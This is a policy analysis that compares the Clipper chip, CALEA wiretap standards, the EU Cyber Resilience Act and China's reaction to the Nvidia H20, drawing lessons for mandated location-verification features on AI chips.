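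### A chip with a spare key

In 1992, AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. It used DES, a published federal encryption standard, and the government had no copy of the keys. Blaze (2011), who was working in AT&T's research laboratory at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials worried criminals would buy the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement for its encryption. AT&T agreed to switch, and the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices. Officials planned to order 9,000 for about $9 million, according to a memo published by the privacy group EPIC (1993).

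Export controls gave the government further leverage. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Officials offered to ease export restrictions for products that used the new system.

The system relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key and releases it only under set conditions. Each Clipper chip had a permanent secret key, called the unit key, and the Commerce and Treasury departments would each hold one of its two components. The two chips on a call agreed on a temporary session key, which encrypted the conversation. They could not decrypt anything until they had exchanged a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors (16 bits).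 The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

A wiretap would work as follows, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996):

1. Agents with a court order record the call and use the family key to read the serial number.
2. They send the serial number and the authorisation to the two departments, and each returns its component of the unit key.
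3. They combine the components, decrypt the session key, and use that to decrypt the call.

Neither department could unlock a call alone. But the unit key never changed, so agents who had it could decrypt any recording of that device's calls, past or future. NIST acknowledged that the chip had no technical safeguard against this and that protection relied on administrative rules.

### FIPS 185: voluntary and secret

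NIST proposed the system as a federal standard in July 1993, and the Secretary of Commerce approved it the following February. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), use was "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. The standard mainly let agencies order the chips without first getting a waiver from the rule requiring them to use DES.

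Many people doubted that the standard would stay voluntary, with good reason, since criminals could simply buy other encryption. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked for guarantees that it was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the administration would not propose such a law. But according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, government documents that the group later obtained showed that the FBI believed Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory.

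NIST received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry and individual comments were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of these 298 comments, and most of those repeated its points, so the 298 were not all independent judgements. But seven federal bodies also complained that the details of the escrow system were missing, and a member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free".

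The cipher, Skipjack, was secret. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals raised concerns about this, and some said nobody could evaluate a secret cipher. NIST answered that a few outside experts had examined Skipjack and that secrecy was essential, because anyone who knew the design could build compatible devices without the escrow feature. An organisation needed a security clearance and an agreement with the NSA to see the full specification.

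NIST changed the text in response to the comments, for example by adding a requirement for two independently generated key components. But it did not set a measurable level of tamper resistance. The standard required chips to be "highly resistant" to reverse engineering, which NIST said was difficult to quantify. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse engineer one existing chip.

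### The 16-bit checksum

Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow feature without opening a chip. The NSA had lent Blaze a card containing a related chip and agreed that Blaze could publish the results. In April 1994, a few weeks after FIPS 185 took effect, Blaze wrote a paper on how the chips enforced the exchange of access fields.

A receiving chip had to reject false access fields, but it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key inside the field was genuine. It could only check that the checksum matched the current call. A 16-bit checksum has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values, so a random 128-bit field has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

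A cheating caller could feed random fields to a chip until it accepted one, then send that field to the other party. The call would go through with Skipjack's full protection, but agents who intercepted it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable session key. Blaze describes 65,536 attempts as "a very low barrier even in 1993".

A 32-bit checksum would have raised the number of attempts to about 4.3 billion, but the field's three parts already filled its 128 bits, so the designers would have needed a longer one. NIST had kept the cipher secret to prevent people from using it without escrow, and Blaze showed that people could do this with the government's own chip. The cleared experts had reviewed the cipher, but the flaw was in the procedure around it.

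### Few sales and a late withdrawal

AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on the system. It had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encryption devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council, including some models without a Clipper chip. The government was the only major customer, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to the caption of the photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Federal purchasing looked more promising for the Fortezza card, a related product that gave computers escrowed encryption. The NSA sought 750,000 cards for the Defense Department's message network.

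Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the checksum flaw. A database of everyone's keys was an obvious target. Software was also making encryption almost free, while Clipper required a special chip in a device that cost over $1,000.

The government then tried to use export rules to spread key escrow. In November 1995, NIST published draft criteria under which companies could export stronger encryption software if it had an escrow feature that users could not disable. These criteria are a closer precedent for the Chip Security Act than FIPS 185 is, because a company that wanted foreign sales would have had to include the feature. But the government gave up on escrow by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. FIPS 185 remained a federal standard until NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards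 (FIPS)* (2015) withdrew it as obsolete.

### CALEA: a duty first, then a standard

CALEA required phone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls, deliver them to police with legal authority, and provide "call-identifying information", such as the number dialled. They also had to protect all other communications. The Act did not authorise police to dictate the design of equipment. Companies that followed a published industry standard had a safe harbour, much like the EU's presumption of conformity, but they could choose to comply in another way. They had to comply even if no standard existed, and courts could fine those that did not up to $10,000 a day.

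A committee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) began work on a standard in early 1995. The *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how the work became deadlocked. At the industry's request, the FBI submitted a detailed description of the interface it wanted. The committee's draft, finished in spring 1997, left out several features the FBI had requested, and law enforcement agencies voted it down. The FBI's list of missing features became known as the "punch list". One item would have let police keep listening to a conference call while the suspect was on hold.

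The trade journalist Gregson reports in *Law Enforcement Kills Wiretap Standard, CALEA Funds on Hold* that a revised draft also failed that autumn. Police agencies cast 186 votes against it, and industry cast 26 in favour. Wireless companies regarded this as ballot-stuffing. The FBI replied that state and local police deserved a say because the law affected them.

The committee then switched to TIA's own voting procedure. No police agency belonged to the organisations involved, so only companies could vote, and they approved the draft unanimously. TIA and a partner body published the draft in December 1997 as J-STD-025, an interim standard that was valid for three years and contained none of the punch-list items.

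In March 1998, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, petitioned the FCC, arguing that the standard went too far because it gave police the contents of data packets and the location of the antenna towers that mobile phones were using. The Justice Department and the FBI also petitioned that month, asking for nine more features, known as the "punch list". EPIC, the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FCC to reject both the standard and the punch list, and complained that the drafting had been effectively closed to outsiders.

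### Settling the dispute

Six weeks before the October 1998 deadline, the FCC found that no carrier could meet it with available technology and extended the deadline to June 2000. In August 1999, the FCC kept the two features that privacy groups opposed and added six of the nine that the FBI had requested.

Industry and privacy groups appealed over four of the additions and both of the original features. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the D.C. Circuit appeals court struck down the four additions. It held that Congress had given industry the first chance to write the standard, and that the FCC could change it only after identifying a deficiency. One addition would have given police every digit a caller pressed after a call connected, including bank account numbers. The FCC's lawyer told the judges that the agency had addressed privacy "with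 a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The FCC had also failed to justify the cost. By its own figures, the punch list would add $414 million, or 45%, to the $916 million cost of the core standard.

The court upheld the antenna-tower rule. The FCC had explained its reasoning and rejected a request from New York's police to pinpoint phones by combining signals from several towers.

In April 2002, the FCC's *Order on Remand* restored all four additions with a fuller explanation and gave carriers until 30 June to provide them. The standard had taken nearly three years to write, and the dispute over its contents lasted another four and a half. Congress had also set aside money to pay for changes to older equipment. The FBI spent about $450 million reimbursing carriers, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance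 for Law Enforcement Act*. In 2006, the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* set out how broadband and internet-telephony providers should comply too.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American phone companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

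J-STD-025 set out how to collect and deliver intercepted calls, but it did not cover the software a carrier uses to control its wiretaps. An intruder who controlled that software might be able to see whom the police were watching. It is unclear whether a standard for the software would have kept the hackers out.

The FCC responded by ruling that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks. It listed measures that it considered necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a carrier could adopt all of them and still not know whether it complied. Communications Daily's *Texas Groups Ask 5th Circuit to Overrule FCCs Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025) reports a legal challenge to this reading of the 1994 law. The FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling in November 2025. Three trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on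 CALEA* (2025), arguing that prescriptive rules had made it harder to keep networks safe.

### The two cases compared

| | Clipper chip | CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard | The NSA; NIST published it | An industry committee, with FBI proposals; the FCC added features |
| Who could inspect it | Organisations with a clearance and an NSA agreement | Anyone, once published |
| What the law required | Nothing | The ability to carry out wiretaps, by any suitable design |
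| What companies deployed | At most 15,000 AT&T devices by early 1996 | Wiretap functions across phone networks |
| Time taken | 10 months from announcement to standard | Nearly 8 years from the Act to the last disputed features |

The government could finish FIPS 185 quickly because no one else had to agree to it, but it then found few willing buyers. CALEA's standard took much longer, partly because companies, police and privacy groups could all block or challenge it. Carriers probably deployed it more because the law required them to than because of the standard's quality.

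### How far the analogy to AI chips goes

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares Clipper with the Chip Security Act. It warns that security mandates can drive foreign buyers to other suppliers, and claims, without figures or a source, that Clipper cost American companies sales. Since AT&T sold so few devices, any losses probably came more from the export limits on other strong encryption. The worry about foreign trust is still reasonable, because buyers abroad can't easily confirm that a feature does only what the US government says it does.

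Clipper's purpose was to let officials hear what people said. A location check needs only a random number, a signature and a measured time, a point CSIS attributes to supporters. The check reveals where a chip is and when it is running, but someone who broke into a landmark server could not use the timing protocol itself to read a customer's model weights. The check can also be deliberately coarse, like the antenna-tower rule. An operating licence would be closer to the wiretap systems, because someone who stole the signing key could gain control over other people's chips.

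The market for AI chips also differs from Clipper's. Almost anyone with a telephone was a potential Clipper customer and could use cheap encryption software instead. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and no free program can replace an AI chip. A government could therefore negotiate a workable feature with a few chip designers and cloud companies. But the large buyers are unlikely to be the main smugglers, so a standard that suited only them could miss the customers who matter most to export enforcement.

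Clipper is a better guide than CALEA to who might cheat. Phone companies disputed the cost and scope of wiretaps but had little reason to sabotage them secretly. A Clipper user who wanted strong encryption without the government's key was much like a smuggler who wants a working chip without a truthful location report. Blaze's attack would not work on a properly signed reply, because guessing a valid signature is impractical. But Blaze needed only the commands available to any programmer, so testers of a location check should try to cheat through its ordinary software before they turn to laboratory equipment.

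CALEA is the better guide to the legal risks. It defined "call-identifying information", but much of the litigation was still about what that definition covered. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act does not define "reliable verification" or "significant confidence". Unlike CALEA, it also provides no safe harbour for companies and no way for anyone to challenge a standard they think is deficient.

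## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: a law that commissions its standards

European law on product security has a safe harbour and a procedure for objecting to a deficient standard, which only member states and the European Parliament can use. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to microprocessors. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to show that a product meets the Act's security requirements before they sell it there. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

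### From a general requirement to a detailed standard

The Act sets "essential requirements", which describe results in general terms. For example, a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings and protect the data it stores and sends. The Act does not name an encryption algorithm or specify how a chip should store a key.

Those details come from standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of three standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the standards by a deadline. The Commission then assesses each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a product built to a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers. For example, if the standard covers secure start-up but not updates, the presumption applies only to start-up.

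Following a standard remains voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow one must explain in its technical documentation how the product complies. CALEA's safe harbour gave phone companies a similar choice, but Congress left it to industry to start work on the standard.

The Commission can also write the details itself, in "common specifications", but only if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something that doesn't fit the request. Second, the Commission must have cited no standard and expect to cite none within a "reasonable period", which ends at most a year after the drafting deadline. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

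### Which class an AI chip belongs to

A product's class determines who may assess it. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are independent organisations that a member state has approved.

| Class | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything not listed below | By the manufacturer, with or without a standard |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors and custom chips with security functions; network cards | By the manufacturer if it follows cited standards in full; otherwise by a notified body |
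| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors; hypervisors | By a notified body, or through an approved EU certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards; hardware devices with security boxes | Through an EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

Springlex's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) reproduces the definitions of the important classes, which do not mention GPUs or AI accelerators. They describe a microprocessor as a chip that carries out "central processing functions", which fits a CPU better than a GPU. They describe an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) as a chip designed at least partly for a specific function or application. That fits Google's AI chips well and Nvidia's more programmable GPUs less well.

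Either kind of chip belongs in class I only if its security functions are meant to protect something beyond the chip. Secure boot that protects only the GPU's own firmware might not qualify a chip, but confidential computing probably would, because it protects a customer's virtual machine and model weights.

An accelerator with confidential computing seems more likely to fall in Class I, because the definition of an ASIC covers chips that provide security functions in addition to their main job. A chipmaker could still argue for the default class, because under recitals reproduced on the Norwegian site Europalov, a product's core functionality determines its class, and an accelerator's core function is arithmetic.

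The Act applies to products supplied on the EU market, so it may not cover chips that a company never sells. A separate directive covers most cloud services. If Google kept its chips in its own data centres and only rented out computing time, it would probably not have to assess them under the Act.

The classes also give CPU makers an incentive to keep tamper resistance below the level that class II specifies, because a chip designed to meet that level moves up from class I and its maker can no longer assess it alone. Class II has no entry for tamper-resistant ASICs, so an accelerator classed as an ASIC would apparently stay in class I however well protected it is.

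### One accelerator, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell a new accelerator in Germany from January 2028. The chip has an identity key, secure boot and confidential computing, and the company treats it as a class I ASIC. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The company assesses the security risks in the chip's intended use and works out how the essential requirements apply.
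2. It looks in the Official Journal for standards that cover those requirements.
3. If cited standards cover all of them and the company follows the standards in full, it can assess the chip itself.
4. If the standards cover only some requirements, the company takes the rest to a notified body. The body either examines the chip's design and a sample, or approves and monitors the company's whole quality system.
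5. The company completes its technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the chip or its packaging.
6. After the sale, it provides free security updates, in most cases for at least five years.

If the standard is late, the notified body has to examine everything in step 4. The company must still comply and can still sell the chip, but the delay adds an outside assessment that a manufacturer of a default-class product could avoid.

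CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) lists approved ways to meet each requirement and describes how to check that a chip meets it. For secure start-up, an assessor would review the documentation, test that the function works and try to defeat it. The chip would pass only if the first two checks succeeded and the attack failed. By contrast, the S.A.F.E. review of Caliptra did not give a pass or fail.

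However, neither the draft nor its companion for tamper-resistant chips covers ASICs. The company in the example would need a different standard, so the choice between "microprocessor" and "ASIC" could determine whether it can assess its own product.

### Common Criteria and EUCC

A manufacturer may also be able to use a security certificate. The EU based its certification scheme on Common Criteria, an international scheme with a wider scope than FIPS 140-3. Buyers, manufacturers or governments write a protection profile, which sets out the threats and requirements for a type of product, such as smartcards. The manufacturer then describes its own product in a security target, which may claim to meet the profile. An approved laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

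The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A product with a higher level does not necessarily have more security functions. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and indicates how capable an attacker the laboratory imitated. Laboratories rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs.

Class II covers microprocessors designed for AVA_VAN levels 2 and 3. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) describes the attackers at these levels as having low but not negligible potential, so even a class II chip may not withstand an attack by a state laboratory.

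The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". Under the Act, a certificate at either level can replace a notified body's assessment of the requirements it covers, but only after the Commission adopts a further legal act naming the scheme. According to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, the Commission was still refining the conditions, and some participants asked what would happen to a product if its certificate were withdrawn.

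### The state of play in late 2026

No chip standard under the Act is finished. The Commission requested standards in February 2025, and the first was published on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard sets out general principles for managing security over a product's life. But *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an overview by IBF Solutions, a firm that specialises in CE marking, reports that there are no plans to cite it in the Official Journal. Without that citation, following the standard will not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

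| Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| General principles | Published; no plan to cite it |
| Handling of vulnerabilities | In preparation; citation expected |
| Microprocessors with security functions | Draft; publication planned for 10 February 2027 |
| Tamper-resistant microprocessors | Draft; publication planned for 10 February 2027 |
| General technical measures | Originally due 30 October 2027 |

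The two chip drafts completed their consultation stage in April 2026, almost four months behind schedule. In June, the Commission told its expert group that the standards for microprocessors, microcontrollers and smartcards were "reaching a final stage". In November, it extended the deadline for all product-specific standards by three months, from 30 October 2026 to 30 January 2027. The planned publication dates come from catalogue entries that predate this extension, so they may also be delayed.

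The main duties still begin on 11 December 2027. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) noted in July that moving the drafting deadlines would not change the law's dates, and in December Stanislavova gave the same start date.

The "reasonable period" for a chip standard could run until 30 January 2028, a year after the new deadline. If the Commission still expected to cite the standard by then, it could not issue common specifications in the meantime. A class I manufacturer could therefore have neither a cited standard nor common specifications for the first seven weeks after the duty begins, and would need a notified body for every requirement during that time.

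Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The final report on an incident is due within a month. Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

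These duties also cover products sold before September. If criminals used a flaw in the H100's firmware to steal customers' data, Nvidia would have to report it even though the chip dates from 2022.

### Complaints and replies

Delays to the standards are a common worry. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu calls the standards the most important piece of "missing machinery". In its draft amendment, the European Commission attributed the new deadlines to "procedural and technical complexities". That explanation is plausible, given that there are more than 30 standards, but manufacturers still have to meet the original date.

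Chip companies also complained about the definitions. Eurosmart's *CRA*, a response from a digital-security trade association, made 31 comments and warned that vague or broad categories could lead to products being misclassified. It singled out tamper resistance and microprocessors. The final text ties tamper-resistant microprocessors to AVA_VAN levels, which laboratories can test, but it is much less helpful to an accelerator maker choosing between the default class and class I.

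Other companies worried that routine security fixes would create disproportionate compliance work. The Commission published guidance in July 2026, and the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomed it for reducing that risk. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding, though the firm expects authorities and notified bodies to consult it.

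There may also be too few notified bodies. At a meeting in June, members of the expert group warned that competition for them could intensify, partly because some manufacturers of default-class products may want an outside assessment too. Earlier in the meeting, the Commission had described ways to accredit assessors before the standards are ready. Members also asked whether notified bodies could accept test reports from laboratories outside the EU, which matters to American and Taiwanese chip companies. The minutes record no direct reply on either point.

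The Act places lighter duties on open-source developers. It generally does not treat open-source software as a commercial product unless its maker earns money from it. Organisations that support such software for commercial use are "stewards" and must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities. The CHIPS Alliance would probably be a steward for Caliptra's firmware, while a company that built Caliptra into a chip would be responsible for the chip.

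The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, objects that manufacturers have no deadline for passing fixes back to the projects whose code they use. This is a serious gap for shared security code, because if one chipmaker fixed a Caliptra bug in its own products, its competitors' chips could stay vulnerable until it shared the fix. The foundation also complained that ENISA's platform accepted only manual reports and allowed only two accounts per organisation. ENISA had said in June that it would add features after September, and might consider an automated connection for manufacturers once it saw how they used the platform.

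### Protecting the buyer or restricting the buyer

The Act is meant to protect a product's users, whereas export rules limit who may use the product and where. CENELEC's draft standard for microprocessors reflects this difference. The incidents it aims to prevent include theft of the user's data, malicious control of the device and attacks on other networks, but not a chip being in a country where export rules prohibit it.

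The draft does, however, have a category for "untrusted end-users", meaning legitimate users who may try to get around a device's restrictions. It requires low tamper resistance against them, at AVA_VAN level 1. A smuggler with a location-checked GPU would be a similar adversary. An export agency could borrow the category, but it would need to require a much higher level against a well-funded smuggler or a state.

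The reporting duties would be of little use to an export agency. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A smuggler who extracted a key from their own server would have that permission, so the manufacturer would not have to report the attack as active exploitation.

The two kinds of law could still apply to the same chip. The Act covers remote services that a manufacturer designs, or has others design, if the product cannot perform one of its functions without them. If Nvidia ran the landmark servers for a location check that the US government required, the servers would probably count as part of the GPUs it sold in Europe, and Nvidia would then have to secure them under EU law. If an independent operator designed and ran the servers, as CSET prefers, they might fall outside the Act, but Nvidia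 would still have to secure the part of the check that runs on the chip.

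## China: the Nvidia H20 inquiry and separate standards

Opponents of mandatory chip security features warn that foreign customers will avoid chips that the US government can track. Their main example is the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In July 2025, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether anyone could locate the H20 or switch it off remotely, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from using it. The case shows that even proposing such features can cause political problems. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary buyers would react, because no law required the H20 to have these features and China already wanted to replace American chips.

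### The summons and the guidance to buyers

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device, and to hand over supporting documents. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the CAC cited unnamed American AI experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, which *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) interprets as a reference to the Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

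Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. A company that fails to fix or report a security flaw faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), roughly the release price of two H100s. A formal cybersecurity review was a much bigger threat. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and companies outside critical infrastructure became wary of buying them.

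Chinese authorities were already contacting Nvidia's customers, although the company did not face a formal review at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest against using the chip for government or national security work, including such work by private companies.

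### Allegation, evidence and industrial policy

The CAC's notice named no expert and identified no vulnerable component. The tracking claim had some basis, since Brass and Aarne had argued in 2024 that a location check based on timing would probably need no new hardware. The US AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons, also told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. But these sources show only that Nvidia could add a location check, not that the H20 was already reporting its position. The remote shutdown claim had less support, since nobody had yet fabricated the leading designs for chips that need a licence to operate.

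Nvidia can't easily prove its denial either, because a researcher who finds no backdoor may have missed one, and much of Nvidia's software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues found undocumented registers on the H100. Buyers can't tell what these registers do, though they aren't evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia could also add a function later through a signed firmware update.

Beijing had other reasons to discourage H20 purchases. On 21 July, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems. CSIS notes that Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in the Chinese GPU designers Biren and Moore Threads. The Micron case shows that China will exclude an American chipmaker even when the US has no plan to track its products.

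*China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* attributes the H20's cool reception partly to wariness about American control over China's supply of advanced GPUs. A Chinese cloud company that lost access to the chip in April and regained it in July had good reason to find a second supplier, even if it believed Nvidia's denial. According to Geopolitechs, scepticism about the chip also rose after American officials publicly called it a "fourth-generation" product whose sale could slow Huawei's growth.

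Nvidia's falling market share is not evidence for one of these explanations over another. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of China's AI server market at 55% in 2025, down from about 95% in 2022, and Chinese designers' share at 41%. The United States began restricting sales in October 2022, nearly three years before the summons, so the restrictions probably caused much of the decline.

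Some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, which are more powerful than the H20, in October 2026. Few customers would have more reason to fear an American tracking function. But the university may have judged that it could keep the chips off the internet, and one purchase doesn't represent the whole market. Smugglers can charge up to twice the original price, which is broader evidence that demand has survived the warnings.

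Beijing's response to the American chip bills in July 2026 also focused on trade. Chow quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who accused the United States of "politicising" and "weaponising" trade and technology and urged it to stop obstructing Chinese companies. The quoted statement did not mention backdoors or tracking, but that doesn't show that Beijing had stopped worrying about location checks, because the spokesperson was responding to three bills together, two of which would restrict sales directly.

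### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Shortly after the summons, Nvidia argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It said that governments and companies had worked together to remove the danger when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in CPUs, and that a law requiring a new weakness would do the opposite. Nvidia accepted features such as a phone's remote wipe, on the grounds that they are optional software under the user's control.

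This is a good argument against kill switches, for the same reason that a stolen licensing key would be so dangerous. It is much weaker against ping-based location checks, because signing a random number doesn't give anyone the power to stop the chip. Nvidia's warning about the Clipper chip is also slightly inaccurate. The post refers to flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the flaw Blaze published let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access.

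In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Less than a year later, Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

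Pressure in Washington helps explain the change. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

Nvidia's statements don't strictly contradict each other, since software that a customer knowingly installs is not a hidden hardware function. But a foreign neocloud can no longer count on having a choice about whether to install such software, which Nvidia's 2025 post treated as essential. A cautious buyer would therefore want both a truthful description of the chip as it is now and limits on what its maker can add later.

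### China's standards and purchasing lists

China is also developing its own rules for trusting AI hardware. In August 2025, it published GB/T 45958-2025, a national standard that sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms and took effect in February 2026. Its publication soon after the H20 summons was probably a coincidence, because national standards usually take much longer than that to write. The prefix "GB/T" marks a national standard that is recommended, not compulsory. A state-owned company could still make it binding on a supplier by including it in a tender, much as American agencies do with NIST guidance.

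Government purchasing puts more direct pressure on chipmakers. Since December 2023, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a state secrecy-testing body have published lists of products that passed "secure and reliable" evaluations. The first list had 18 processors, all from Chinese companies. Purchasing rules issued at the same time directed government bodies to require secure and reliable processors and operating systems.

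The evaluations began with CPUs, operating systems and databases, not AI accelerators. Domestic accelerators gained official preference separately. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that China's industry ministry had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a list of approved suppliers for government buyers.

The secure-and-reliable evaluators assess the developer as well as the product, including the developer's core technology and its ability to keep developing and supplying the product. Nvidia could publish all its firmware and still do badly on this evaluation, because the US government could block its next shipment. Removing a location check would therefore probably do little to restore sales to Chinese government buyers.

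Separate national standards can partly converge, as they did for an earlier security chip. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which NIST used in its location-label prototype, stores keys and measurements of a computer's start-up software. The Trusted Computing Group wrote the specification, and ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009. China had published the specification for a domestic counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), in 2007. The TCM does much the same job with Chinese cryptographic algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. China also restricted the sale of foreign encryption products, so a PC maker could not assume that every market would accept the same security chip.

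The next version, TPM 2.0, which ISO and IEC adopted in 2015, lets chipmakers choose from a list of algorithms that includes the three Chinese ones. SPDM has supported the Chinese algorithms since version 1.2. Chinese and American accelerators could therefore exchange the same kinds of messages while using different cryptography.

Some duplication would remain. The same firmware file has one hash under the American SHA-384 algorithm and a different one under SM3, so a verifier that accepted both would need two sets of reference values. Governments would still have to decide whose certificates to trust. A Chinese agency might accept a certificate signed by Huawei and reject one signed by Nvidia, even if both arrived in correctly formatted SPDM messages.

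### Buyers outside China

CSIS expects suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if foreign buyers associate American chips with tracking, but gives no purchasing data. Its closest parallel is the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying or decided against. CSIS attributes this to concern about American control through embedded software, to rising costs and to a wish for strategic autonomy, so the example can't show how much the software alone mattered.

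Large buyers of AI chips also have few alternatives, because four of the five largest designers are American and the fifth is Huawei. A data-centre operator in India or Indonesia that rejected Nvidia over American tracking would probably buy another American chip or a Chinese one, and the Chinese chip could raise similar worries about Beijing. CSIS's argument may become stronger if other designers reach the same scale.

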